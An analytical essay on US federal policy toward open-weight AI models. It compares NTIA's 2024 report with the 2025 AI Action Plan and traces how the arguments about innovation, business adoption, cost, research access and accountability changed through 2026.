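# Which arguments for open-weight AI survived the 2025 change of US administration

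## Open-weight models and the two federal positions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since 2023, two US administrations have had to decide whether companies may keep publishing such models freely. Under President Biden, the case for allowing them rested on innovation, competition, research access, transparency and spreading market power. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the case shifted to American values and rivalry with China.

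Both administrations favoured open models, but the change in argument has practical consequences. A government that tolerates open weights because it judges the risk to be low has a reason to stop if the risk rises. One that wants them mainly to compete with China will watch for different developments.

### What a developer releases

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values by running the model through many examples, and the finished weights encode what the model has learned. Many developers keep their weights private. Google's main model, Gemini, is closed in this way. People use it through a web page or connect their software to it through an API (application programming interface), and they receive only its answers. Google has also released models that people can download, according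 to Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024).

In the strict sense, an "open-source" AI model comes with not only its weights but also its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. But computer scientists disagree about the definition, according to *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2024). Federal officials who praise open-source AI usually mean models with open weights. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy document of July 2025, gives "open-source and open-weight" models a single definition, which covers any model the public can download and modify.

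The fullest official account of the effects of releasing model weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA treated openness as a spectrum. A developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, widen access in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such a licence is hard to enforce. Making the weights public, however, has three consequences.

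Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training left out. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. It also lets users remove the developer's safeguards and share the altered copy. People get round the safeguards of closed models too, through prompting or paid fine-tuning services, but the developer of a closed model can screen the traffic. NTIA judged that such defences do not reliably work on a model with public weights.

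The developer also can no longer take the model back or see what people do with it. A hosting platform can delete the file, but earlier downloads remain and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host that anyone could pressure to remove the file.

Users can also run the model on their own machines or rented ones. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it without sending records to the developer, but this also means the developer cannot watch for misuse. NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models are more likely to need commercial data centres, which can be sent legal takedown requests. That option is not available when someone runs a small model on a private computer.

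### From one executive order to another

The Biden administration began by ordering a study of open-weight models, without settling its position on them. In section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, a general order on AI issued on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report on 30 July.

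*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, counted 326 comments rather than 332. Individuals submitted 241 of them, 81 anonymously, while firms submitted 30 and think tanks and universities 25. The anonymous writers strongly favoured open-source systems. NTIA said its findings were based in large part on the comments and meetings. Aaronson and Moreno were sceptical, and concluded that officials in all three countries had done little to respond to what people told them. The comments are probably better evidence of which arguments people were making in 2024 than of any public mandate for NTIA's conclusions.

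President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the White House confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and required them to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance". The NTIA report fell within that review, but the only documents the new order listed for revision were two memoranda from the White House budget office.

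A second public consultation drew more than 10,000 responses, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Three officials signed the Action Plan, which was released on 23 July 2025: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who signed as national security adviser.

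### What force the two documents have

Neither federal position is law. NTIA's report advised the president and could not itself permit or forbid the release of any model. An administration that wanted to restrict a release on that advice would have needed separate legal authority. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible routes but left the legal question open.

The Action Plan carries more political weight because it comes from the White House, but its key proposals are "just that — proposals", in the words of CSET, and they are limited to what the federal government can do. On the day the Plan was released, President Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of it into effect. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and ideological bias in the models the government buys, but none was devoted to the passage on open models.

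The White House plan is better placed to set an agenda than the NTIA report was, because three of the president's senior advisers signed it. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the executive branch has few ways to spend money or make rules, and that much of its influence comes from the signals it sends to agencies and companies. He thought the NTIA report was far more positive about open models than Biden's order had been, but poorly placed to set an agenda.

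### The two conclusions

NTIA considered three options: restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks while keeping the ability to respond, or accept and even promote openness. It chose the second because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government leave current models unrestricted and gather evidence on marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. The government would compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance and could intervene if a model crossed them, if necessary by limiting access to the weights.

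NTIA objected to the third course mainly because simply accepting openness would leave the government less able to understand new risks as they developed, and rewarding it might make some of those risks worse. Yet the agency also borrowed from that course, suggesting subsidies for open models and praising the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme, then in its pilot phase, that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models.

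In the Action Plan, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" is one of fifteen headings under the first of three pillars, as the official web page, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, sets them out. The text under it, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy, is short. Whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create "a supportive environment" for those who do. Five recommended actions follow:

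- improve the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
- bring more private computing, data and models into the NAIRR pilot;
- build a lasting organisation to run the NAIRR;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research;
- have NTIA bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

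The last task went to NTIA, which had also run the Biden consultation, as the Open Source Initiative noted in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the Plan does not encourage federal agencies to use open models themselves, although NTIA had listed procurement rules among the ways a government could promote them.

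The Action Plan is close to an option that NTIA considered but did not adopt as its main approach. In practice, a company with a model ready to publish could do so in both 2024 and 2025.

### Was the embrace a departure?

Two days after the Plan appeared, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published *The AI Action Plan* (2025), which listed the embrace of open models "as a strategic imperative" among the Plan's most striking departures from the Biden administration. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected and recalled that Biden's team had a reputation for being less friendly to open models, which had led Meta and others to campaign publicly for them. Lambert also saw a shift in federal policy.

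The record from July 2024 makes the claim hard to accept as it stands. NTIA announced its report under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and the first sentence of its press release (2024) describes the agency as "embracing openness". Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, used the same phrase and tied it to American leadership in a statement quoted in RFID Journal's *U.S. Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*. Axios used the word "embraces" in its headline. The Trump side's support should not have been a complete surprise either, since O'Brien reported at the time that JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, had already spoken strongly in favor of open-source AI.

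So the embrace itself was a year old. The reasons and the conditions are another matter. Geopolitics was one of five headings under which NTIA weighed risks and benefits, and it produced arguments on both sides. In the Action Plan the need for American leadership in open models comes with no opposing consideration. NTIA's support was also conditional on the evidence, while the Plan's passage on open models contains no threshold, no monitoring and no reserved option to restrict. (Elsewhere the Plan does call for security testing of frontier models, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government review before release, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.)

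AEI's claim holds if the stress falls on "strategic imperative", but it also depends on which earlier position the Action Plan is compared with. The plan differs greatly from the October 2023 order, which cited substantial security risks, but much less from the position in July 2024, because officials had already made a good part of the change while Biden was president. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told O'Brien that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view".

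### Comparing the arguments

An argument's wording, premise and policy use do not always survive together. The phrase "American leadership" survived the change of administration, but most of the argument behind it changed. Raimondo used the phrase in 2024, and it appears in the title of Trump's January 2025 order. For Raimondo, leadership would come from openness combined with preparation for the risks, while in the order it comes from removing barriers, namely Biden's AI policies.

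Each argument therefore needs three checks: whether officials kept using its wording after January 2025, whether they still relied on the same factual claim, and whether the argument still supported the same kind of measure. Based on the answers, the arguments fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Wording | Premise | Policy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same or close | The same | Much the same |
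| Given new reasons | Often similar | Different | Still favours open weights |
| Dropped | Absent | No longer in official use | None |
| Revived | Absent in 2025, back by December 2026 | The old one, perhaps updated | Supports a current proposal |

The last group requires looking beyond the Action Plan to later federal documents and to what companies told the government, including the July 2026 industry letter against restricting open-weight models.

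The two main documents are hard to compare because their lengths differ so much. NTIA's report runs to about fifty pages before its notes, while the Action Plan makes its case for open models in eight sentences, some 165 words. Almost anything in the report will be missing from the Plan, so the absence of an argument from the Plan is weak evidence that the administration rejected it. The evidence would be stronger if officials had also reversed a measure that rested on the argument, contradicted its premise, or left it out of several later documents where it would have helped them.

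The two documents also had different assignments. Biden's order required NTIA to cover benefits and risks, and its report covered both. Trump's order required a plan to sustain American dominance, which encourages a different vocabulary whatever the plan's writers thought about openness. The documents also differ slightly in the models they cover. The Action Plan has no size limit, while NTIA's report formally covered models with at least ten billion parameters. NTIA itself found this limit awkward because Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below it yet outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

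The hardest problem in attributing new arguments to the new administration is that the competition and the technology changed at the same time. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, the month of the inauguration. By July, Interconnects reported, most start-ups that adapted open models were building on Qwen, another Chinese family. Models also grew more capable. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, but that judgement has to be made again for each generation of models. A Democratic president would have faced the same Chinese competition and the same technology in 2025, and might have changed the argument too. An argument that first appears after the inauguration may therefore have little to do with the new president. The best check is whether Biden's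 officials had already begun to make it in 2024.

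## Innovation, business adoption and control over data

The business case for open-weight models changed very little between 2024 and 2025. It has four parts. A start-up can build a product on another company's model without paying to train its own. An organisation can keep sensitive records on machines it controls. A customer with a copy of the weights depends less on any one vendor. Any company with enough computing power can host the same weights, so hosts have to compete, which should push the price of using the model down towards the cost of the computing.

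NTIA made the start-up argument in 2024, listing products that small firms could build around an open model, such as chatbots, search engines and tools for legal analysis. It also warned that an established AI company might cut off API access for a start-up that threatened its business. Software firms had a similar worry in 2026. Fitz Nowlan, who oversees AI at the software company SmartBear, was testing Chinese open-weight models partly to avoid relying on a lab that might launch a competing product, as Kulp (2026) reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*.

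### The wording in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The table below compares the NTIA report and the Action Plan with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft published. More than 200 companies and organisations signed the letter, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Argument | NTIA, July 2024 | Action Plan in AGORA's copy, July 2025 | Letter on Microsoft's site, July 2026 |
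|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | "lower the barrier to entry for smaller actors" | "startups can use them flexibly" | "without training one from scratch" |
| Sensitive data | "without sharing data with third parties" | "sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors" | "control their own data" |
| Dependence on a vendor | "potentially reducing switching costs" | "without being dependent on a closed model provider" | "locked into a single provider" |
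| Price | New entrants "would not have to pay for a closed model" | No claim about price | "the right model to the right job at the right cost" |

The argument about sensitive data is the clearest case of one that officials kept. Under both administrations, it rested on the premise that an organisation can run an open-weight model without the developer ever seeing its data. NTIA had healthcare and finance in mind, and the Plan added governments. NTIA treated confidentiality as a benefit in itself, while the Plan treats the need for it as an obstacle to adoption that open models remove. This fits the rest of the Plan, which says under its next heading that "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, is holding back AI's potential, and gives healthcare as an example. Both administrations used the argument to support letting developers continue to publish weights.

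Officials also made this argument abroad. At a 2025 meeting of ministers from Asia-Pacific economies, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, linked open-weight AI to sovereignty, privacy and customisation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

By July 2026 the industry signatories had broadened this point into an argument about customer control. They wrote that organisations want to keep both their data and the knowledge they build up while using AI. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own work owns the result and can move it to another host. With a closed model, the fine-tuned version usually stays with the vendor.

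Open-weight models improve privacy only if the organisation runs the model itself or uses a host it trusts, a condition that none of the three statements in the table spells out. A firm that sends its prompts to DeepSeek's own service is sharing data with a third party, just as it would be with OpenAI. The word "cannot" in the Action Plan is also too strong for many businesses. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists compliance among the areas where closed models still lead. Vendors of closed models commonly offer security audits, terms that satisfy US health-privacy law and a promise to retain no customer data. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the difficulties of open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Still, Kulp found that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere,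 as one would expect from the data argument.

The lock-in argument for open weights is weaker for simple uses. Many firms reach models through a gateway, a service that passes their requests to whichever developer they choose. Changing models on the gateway run by the software company Vercel takes one line of code, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and that applies to closed models too. Users of closed models can still lose access, however. The same report describes Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5, which returned to the gateway on 1 July 2026 after a three-week export-control suspension. Its traffic soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, so most of the earlier customers had evidently switched to something else. A company running downloaded weights would not have needed to find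 a replacement.

The Plan's passage on open models leaves out only one part of the business case, price, which industry has since emphasized. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for makers of business software, for example, commented both before and after the change of administration. In 2024 it praised open models for helping to "democratize AI, increase competition, and improve transparency and resiliency". In August 2026 BSA (2026) warned that restrictions would raise costs, and listed lower costs among the main benefits of open models. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that in December BSA made the same argument to lawmakers. By then many firms were struggling with their AI bills.

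### A new task for NTIA

The Action Plan also used the business case for a new purpose, promoting the adoption of open models. In 2024, NTIA wrote that wider access could be "particularly beneficial" to small and medium-sized businesses, but it did not propose recruiting users. It recommended monitoring, which included measuring how long open models took to match new capabilities in closed ones, and acknowledged that monitoring could be costly for smaller companies. In 2025, the White House told the agency to "help drive adoption" among small and medium-sized businesses.

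There is no clear public sign that NTIA had carried out the task by early December 2026. NTIA (2026) announced an industry listening session in March 2026, but it was about AI in radio access networks, the part of a mobile network that connects phones. The agency may still have met businesses privately or made the work part of another programme. Other parts of the Plan have moved faster. In July 2026, GovCIO's *One Year Later* described several of the Plan's recommendations as working federal programmes.

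### How many businesses use open-weight models

Adoption has grown without much help from NTIA, though estimates of its extent vary widely because they measure different things. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that 63% of respondents to a 2025 survey said their organisations used an open-source AI model, with 72% saying so in the technology industry. These figures count any use, however small.

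In May 2026, the research firm SlashData ran a survey with Mozilla of 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

The difference between closed and open models grew with company size. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in businesses with up to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. For open models, it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData blamed the immaturity of tools for deploying and maintaining open models, reasoning that money and expertise could not be the main obstacle because large companies have more of both. That seems plausible, and few developers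 complained about the models' performance. But the survey sampled developers who already work with AI, so it doesn't measure what share of all businesses use open models. Mozilla signed the July 2026 letter.

Traffic data show faster growth. Companies usually pay for AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). Use was less widespread among companies. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

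According to Vercel's notes on method, its open-weight share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers that serve their own models. The share therefore leaves out American open models and anything that a business runs on its own hardware. Because all of the traffic it counts goes to an outside service, the growth is good evidence that customers want cheap models but shows almost nothing about whether they want to keep their data in house.

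Most firms seem to be adding open models to closed ones and choosing between them by task. Gillin interviewed suppliers who recommended smaller models for routine work such as customer and employee self-service. On Vercel's gateway in July, DeepSeek's gains came mostly from personal assistants for consumers. DeepSeek also handled nearly a third of coding tokens, but Anthropic's closed models received more than four-fifths of the spending on coding. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were a leading topic with clients, though he did not yet see them used at scale.

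### What businesses save

List prices suggest that open models offer large savings. ITPro reported on research by Frank Nagle estimating that open models cost up to 84% less to run than closed ones. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a broad capability index and cost 60% as much. It also calculated that the cost of running the cheapest model roughly as capable as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered that cost to some extent even if every model had been closed.

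Actual bills have fallen by less. Vercel compared thousands of teams that used its gateway heavily in both June and July 2026. The median team's cost per token fell by 2.9%. A quarter of the teams cut theirs by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more. These changes include moves between closed models, some of which are also cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token, though DeepSeek's V4 Flash was even cheaper, at a sixteenth.

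A business that runs a model itself must pay for hardware, even when few people are using it, and for engineers to maintain it. The price per token does not include these costs. Infrastructure and computing costs were the most common difficulty in Mozilla's survey, at 27%. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that building products on open models can be much cheaper in the long term than continually paying a closed provider. That is likely for a company with steady, heavy use, but the article gives no figures. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) includes an estimate, repeated elsewhere, that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more without open source. The estimate is easy to misread because it concerns ordinary open-source software, not AI models.

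### Who pays for training

Developers of open-weight models have trouble charging enough to recover what they spent on training, because rival hosts that spent nothing on it can offer the same weights for little more than the cost of computing. This competition gives start-ups cheap access but leaves developers short of money for the next model.

NTIA raised an early form of this objection in 2024, writing that reliance on open models might weaken incentives for expensive research. It also cited two disadvantages that academics had identified. Developers of open models generally do not see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. They also gain less from economies of scale because users customise open models heavily.

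Later figures support the concern. Mozilla reported in 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI usage but 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), drawing on the same Mozilla report, puts the usage share at 20%. A similar gap appears on Vercel's gateway, where the four Chinese developers that Vercel counts handled 36% of tokens in July 2026 but received 8.6% of spending.

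One reply is that developers can give away the weights and sell something else. Brookings lists adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and building agents that carry out tasks inside a company. It cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of very profitable businesses. It concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. An important difference is that Linux grew through many contributions over decades, whereas a model developer must pay for a large training run before it has anything to release. Android is a closer comparison because Google could fund it from its other businesses.

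A large company may also release a model for strategic reasons. NTIA noted that wide adoption can make a firm's technology the standard, bring it free improvements from outside programmers and let it sell licences later. This works best for companies that are already rich, which is why NTIA discussed it as a possible threat to competition.

The most encouraging evidence for open-weight developers is that some have begun to charge more. The open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled in July 2026, and over 90% of that growth went to Moonshot and Z.ai. Their newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, attracted heavy use at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. DeepSeek then raised its own prices on 16 August, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output, according to Mozilla. So an open-weight developer can earn money from a model that rivals are free to host,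 at least while the model is new. It is unknown whether it can earn enough to pay for training, because Vercel estimates spending from list prices and has no data on developers' costs. If prices keep rising, open models will lose some of their appeal to businesses that adopted them to save money.

The largest sums in 2026 went to companies that distribute models. Gillin reported that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, and that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, a gateway like Vercel's, for $7.5 billion. The Action Plan does little to redirect money towards training. Its computing proposals would help start-ups and academics rent chips on better terms, but persuading more small businesses to use open models will not fund the next one if they download the weights for free.

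## Research access and transparency

The federal government has funded open models more as scientific instruments than as business products. But in 2024, people usually made the scientific case for open weights alongside two other claims, and often called all three "transparency."

Research access, inspection and accountability are separate matters, and the Trump administration treated them very differently. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications. Access to the weights lets a scientist repeat a colleague's experiment on exactly the same model. It also lets an auditor inspect the model, for instance by feeding it thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the answers. But if the auditor finds discrimination, the bank need not change anything unless a law, a regulator or public pressure forces it to.

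### Why scientists want the weights

NTIA's 2024 argument about research focused mainly on non-profits and academics, who cannot afford to train large models. With open weights, they could check published results, build new tests of what models can do, or study how much of its training data a model has memorised. NTIA added that some research needs deeper access than closed models offer. But it warned that the overall benefit might be limited, because researchers also need computing power and training data.

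*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators who test a closed model through an API often cannot verify which version they are testing, or whether it matches the one the public uses. The company can also monitor their work and withdraw their access. A downloaded model stays the same, so another laboratory can run the same test on it years later.

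The Action Plan kept this argument and put it more strongly. In AGORA's copy, open models are "essential for academic research", which often relies on a model's weights and training data for "scientifically rigorous experiments". The mention of training data is odd because the Plan's own definition of an open model does not require any data, and most powerful open-weight models come with few details about their training data. Taken literally, the sentence is a case for open-source AI in the strict sense. Yet none of the five actions that follow would require or encourage developers to publish what they trained on. Elsewhere, the Plan would require disclosure from scientists rather than AI companies. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their experiments.

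Research by Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, shows why access to training data matters. The study found that how a model handles facts that ought to be equivalent depends on how often the people or things in them appear in its training text. Researchers can't measure that frequency without seeing the text. According to *Open by design* (2026), published by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Yuan He credited Ai2's language model Olmo, whose training data are public, with making the research possible.

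### Where the money went

Biden and Trump both supported the NAIRR pilot. Biden's October 2023 order directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to launch it, and Trump's Action Plan recommended expanding it. NTIA considered the planned resource small compared with corporate spending. It cited a January 2023 request for $2.6 billion over six years, while Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone. Meta was on course to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while leading universities had hundreds. The Action Plan calls for a "lean and sustainable" operation but does not propose a funding amount.

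Three weeks after the Plan, on 14 August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF promised American scientists a "fully open suite of advanced AI models". Ai2 takes "fully open" to mean publishing the data, methods and intermediate versions as well as the final weights.

Wells's announcement for Nvidia, *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, presented the award as aligned with the Action Plan. But the Plan probably did not cause the award. The agreement's number, 2413244, begins with 24, and NSF normally numbers proposals by the fiscal year in which it receives them. That would date the application to the fiscal year ending in September 2024, when Biden was still president.

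By May 2026 Ai2 had a computing cluster running on Nvidia's B300 systems and had released several models with the project's support. Molmo 2 can interpret video, and its 8-billion-parameter version beat Ai2's earlier 72-billion-parameter model on key benchmarks. Olmo Hybrid, a language model, in some cases matched earlier models using about half the training data. Ai2 also estimated that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, and argued that publishing this work saves other laboratories from repeating it. The whole award equals about 2% of Meta's chip budget for 2024. It can give researchers models to examine in detail, but is unlikely to pay for a rival to the largest commercial ones.

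The Energy Department's programme, the Genesis Mission, is newer, and its spending on open models is harder to determine. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, aiming to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In May 2026 Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, announced that it would supply models to the national laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), which reports the deal, includes an extreme version of the research argument: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model."

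The argument for open weights is much stronger for scientists who study the model itself or need to retrain it on their own data than for those who only use its output. Chemists who ask a model to write code or suggest a material may not care about the weights, as long as they can test the result. Google's main model is closed, yet the American Institute of Physics reported that the company has promised Genesis $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

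On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The first will be Genesis-Science-1, a joint project with the American company Arcee. In its announcement, the department appealed to "open science, reproducibility, and responsible AI" and to "lowering barriers to advanced AI capabilities for the public good" (Department of Energy, 2026). It mentioned neither China nor American leadership. Apart from the programme's name, the statement could have appeared in the NTIA report, which is good evidence that the research argument did not need new reasons to survive.

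The initiative has no published budget to show how much this commitment is worth. On the application site, the Department of Energy (2026) asked universities, companies and laboratories to contribute scientific text, code, expert demonstrations and tests in return for early access and credit. Those offering training text had one week to apply and, if chosen, two more weeks to deliver it. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a system that carries out scientific computing tasks and keeps a reproducible record of its work. The partners do not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

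The totals for Genesis as a whole are far larger, but they do not reveal how much goes to open models:

- Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, gave a figure of $293 million in April.
- In July the department announced over $250 million from its own budget for research awards and over $800 million from outside partners, some of it possibly in goods and services, according to AIP.
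- The White House announced more than $5 billion in "commitments" from 20 agencies the same month. UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026) notes that these include datasets, facilities and future funding opportunities.

By October the programme had 297 projects in its first-year cohort, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

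Over the same period, the president asked Congress to cut the department's ordinary research budget. For fiscal year 2026, he proposed cutting its Office of Science by 14%, including a 56% cut to biological and environmental research, as AIP's *The Week of June 9, 2025* (2025) reported. Senate Republicans proposed a base budget of $8 billion, a 3% cut, according to AIP's *The Week of Dec 1, 2025* (2025). If both percentages are measured from the same base, the president's cut would have been about $1.2 billion, more than four times what the department later announced for Genesis awards. In 2026, he asked for a 15% cut, while a House committee proposed a 1% increase, with 5% more for advanced computing, AIP reported.

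These are proposals, and Congress has been much less willing to cut than the president. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Even so, if Congress had approved the requests, many scientists would have gained free models but lost the grants that pay for their time to use them. NTIA's warning that research depends on more than weights also applies to salaries and laboratories.

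### How accountability dropped out

NTIA's report listed a better chance of finding bias among the social benefits of open weights. Companies, local governments and non-profits were using AI in housing, employment, lending and health care, and open weights would let many more researchers check the models for discrimination. The report connected this to the civil rights community's long tradition of collaborative testing. In housing, for example, testers of different races pose as similar applicants for the same flat.

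The chapter also warned that someone who removes a model's safeguards against biased output could build the altered version into a lending or medical system with little oversight. NTIA called for more research into whether open weights make discrimination substantially worse, but it concluded that open models had already increased the risk of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

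NTIA expected accountability to require more than public weights. It noted that businesses using open models must obey the same federal civil rights laws as those using closed ones. It also recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures from developers of both, and require them "if appropriate". The accountability argument of 2024 therefore supported doing much more than leaving open models alone.

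The Action Plan's passage on open models doesn't mention bias or civil rights, and it treats privacy only as a reason for businesses and governments to keep their data in house. The passage is only eight sentences long, so these omissions alone would prove little, but the Plan also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years to ensure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

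NIST was slow to carry out the order. In August 2026, more than a year later, the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) described a revised version as "in progress" and kept the original summary, including a warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework. It is unclear whether NIST completed the revision that autumn.

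A completed revision might still keep much of the accountability language. The framework describes trustworthy AI systems as "accountable and transparent", which has no obvious connection with any of the three banned subjects. It also describes them as fair, "with their harmful biases managed", and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as diversity, equity and inclusion.

Some of the concerns in NTIA's chapter survived elsewhere in the Plan. It includes measures against deepfakes and calls for privacy and civil liberties protections when the government assembles scientific datasets. The administration also objects to bias in AI models, but it means political bias, which it proposes to address through federal purchasing and testing.

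The argument for inspection also survived, but for a different reason. The Plan says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Its main worry is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. It does not mention open weights here, although they would make such research much easier for anyone outside the large companies.

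The accountability argument meets the test for a dropped argument because it is missing from the passage where it would have helped, and the administration set out to remove related language from existing guidance. The Energy Department revived the familiar phrase "responsible AI" in August 2026 but did not mention bias, civil rights or any way for the public to challenge a developer. Two objections to open models also faded. NTIA had counted misinformation and discrimination by altered models against releasing weights, but federal officials stopped discussing these harms.

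### What the weights leave out

Critics doubt that weights could ever have supported the accountability argument. Tan and colleagues compare open-weight models with ordinary open-source software, where anyone with the code can see how a program works and rebuild it. Weights are the result of training, released without the training data, the decisions about what to exclude from it, or the procedure for shaping the model's behaviour with human feedback. Outsiders can observe that behaviour, but they cannot fully explain it or verify the developer's safety claims.

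NTIA's chapter mentions Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose training data turned out to include documented images of child sexual abuse. Tests on the finished model might have raised suspicions, but confirming them requires examining the data.

Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of weights in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. They also worry about "open-washing", in which companies advertise a system as open while withholding what outsiders need to examine it. DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of R1 but not the data, so the model received the lowest grade, Class III, under the Model Openness Framework. At a workshop Smith and colleagues held, participants from several sectors disagreed about whether openness is enough by itself or depends on how people govern and use a model.

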